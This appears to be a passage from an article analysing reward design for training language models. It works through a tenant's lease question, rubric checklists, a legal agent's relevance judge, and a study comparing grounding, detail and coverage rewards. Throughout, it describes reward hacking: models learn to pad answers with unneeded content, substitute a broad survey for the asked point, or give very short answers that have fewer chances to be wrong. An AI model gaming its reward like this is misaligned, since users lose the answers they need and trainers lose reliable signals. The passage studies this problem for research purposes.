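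Adding that item would not fix a checklist that is too broad. If the five-item lease rubric gained a sixth item of equal weight against off-topic content, A would satisfy two of the six items and B would satisfy four, even if B failed the new one. If the checklist had only the item for the number and the new item, A would score 1, C 0.5 and B 0.

*Thomson* checks its legal research agent's answers in more detail. Training rewards completeness, but a model judge also assesses whether each claim is relevant to the question. The judge separately labels each sentence as material (removing it would change the advice), supporting or non-essential. The reward from these labels is an average over all sentences, so each non-essential sentence lowers it, as in FORK. Unlike in FORK, a sentence can count without matching a rubric item.

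For the lease question, this would penalize C's remark about landlords. It may be less effective against B, because the judge assesses each sentence in the context of the whole report. If the report is a survey of notice law, removing a general rule changes its advice. Detecting the substitution would then depend on the relevance check, and a lenient judge might accept any statement about notice as relevant. The agent's test scores reflect the whole training programme, so they don't show how well either check works.

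### Rewards that make answers say too little

Penalizing surplus content can also teach a model to leave out what the user needs. Ryu and colleagues saw a mild form of this when they replaced F1 with a simple average of precision and recall. Precision rose slightly, from 53.2% to 55.3%, but recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, not far above the original model's 22.6%. A simple average lets a model make up for missing content with higher precision more easily than F1 does.

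FORK can also penalize useful additions. If a statute overrides the lease's notice clause and the rubric doesn't mention the statute, a sentence warning the tenant about it gets no credit.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, show how far a reward can push in either direction. They trained two small models, changing only the reward within each. They combined four signals in different ways:

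- **Grounding:** 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted, and otherwise 0.
- **Detail:** a bonus that grows with the number of supported sentences.
- **Coverage:** the share of rubric points that the answer includes, with optional points counting only once it has all the required ones.
- **Relevance:** 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. The judge considers helpfulness and completeness, among other things, so despite its name this signal doesn't specifically penalize digressions.

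The table shows how Qwen3-4B did on questions it had to answer from a supplied document, the part of the study most like the lease question. The figures are averages from two model judges.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Rubric coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 |
| Grounding | 81% | 43% | 4.6 |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 |
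| Grounding and coverage | 61% | 72% | 13.8 |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 |
| Coverage | 25% | 85% | 28.4 |

The grounding reward halved the number of factual sentences, and the coverage reward tripled it. For the other model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the number fell from about 18 to 7 with the grounding reward and rose to 32 with the coverage reward. These results support FORK's evidence that the reward controls how much a model adds. They are weaker evidence of broadening, because Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't check which extra sentences were needed to answer the questions.

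Their rubrics may also have encouraged breadth. Two models each wrote a rubric for every question, and a third merged the two into one list of up to 25 points. It kept every distinct point and marked a point as required if either rubric did. This was meant to avoid omissions, but it also keeps any unneeded point from either rubric.

When the reward measured only grounding, the Llama model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to be wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues had to add a penalty for answers too short to judge. A grounding-only reward would give full marks to "The lease contains a notice clause" as an answer to the tenant's question, although it is as useless as a survey of notice law. A coverage item that checks for the number of days would prevent this.

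A penalty on length has a similar weakness. *Implicit Compression Regularization (2026)* studied penalties on the length of the reasoning that models write before answering. Stronger penalties shortened the reasoning faster but also lowered accuracy faster, as the models went from cutting redundant steps to thinking too little. A length penalty on answers would also fail to prevent scope substitution, for the same reason that a word limit fails.
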